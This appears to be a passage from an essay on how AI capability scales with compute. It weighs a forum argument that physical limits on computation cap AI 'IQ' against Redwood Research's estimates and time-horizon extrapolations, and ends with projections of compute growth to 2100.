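If returns stay log-linear, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain. Ten more orders of magnitude would raise the record ECI score from 174 to 264 at 9 points each, or to 374 at 20 points each. Better algorithms would add further gains. Forethought guesses that software could add about twelve orders of magnitude. It compares the 10²⁹ FLOP it expects a future model to need with the roughly 10²⁴ operations of learning in a human lifetime, and allows for better data and algorithms than the brain has.

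One argument from online forums uses physical limits on computation to put a ceiling on intelligence. AI models go from nearly always failing a typical test question to nearly always getting it right when effective compute grows about tenfold. Among people, the same change takes about 50 IQ points. If the two scales match, each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 points. An AI system with an IQ of 1,000 would then need 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute than one with an IQ of 100. The Sun could power perhaps 25 orders of magnitude more computation than today's chips perform, so an IQ of 3,000 would be out of reach anywhere in the solar system, even with better algorithms.

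A ceiling follows from the logarithm, but its height depends on the exchange rate, which in this argument ranges from 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude. With 25 orders of magnitude from hardware and 12 from software, the highest possible score is about 1,000 at the lower rate and 3,800 at the higher one. IQ has little meaning at such levels, because it ranks people against one another and there are few data above about 145. Test designers also choose how hard their questions are, so how quickly AI models master them partly reflects those choices.

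Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with very large error bars, that each tenfold increase moves an AI system up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. Each increase also provides three times as many copies, each working 25% faster. On the usual IQ scale, 1.2 standard deviations is 18 points, about a third of the forum's rate. Ten such steps would still be an enormous gain of about 12 standard deviations, since the best person in a profession of two million is only about five above the middle.

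The main reply to the forum argument is that equal steps need not be equally valuable. Redwood Research observes that the best people in AI research seem to achieve far more than typical ones, so another step near the top may be worth more than a step lower down. In other fields, ability beyond the best human may add little. Some problems are also impossible to solve below a certain level of ability, so a single step can open up a whole field. Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, as in the Llama and Qwen data, ten such increases would multiply it by about 30,000, turning a horizon of 64 hours into nearly a thousand working years. Nobody can test such an extrapolation today. Even according to the forum argument, a lead of 100 points is enough to win reliably in any contest of wits, so a ceiling in the thousands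 is no reason to expect AI to stay close to human ability.

How many of these steps developers take this century depends mostly on how compute grows after the economic ceiling. If compute grows fivefold a year until 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that, developers could use up the whole range by 2080. If it grows linearly after 2030 instead, compute in 2100 will be only 57 times its 2030 level, which is less than two steps.
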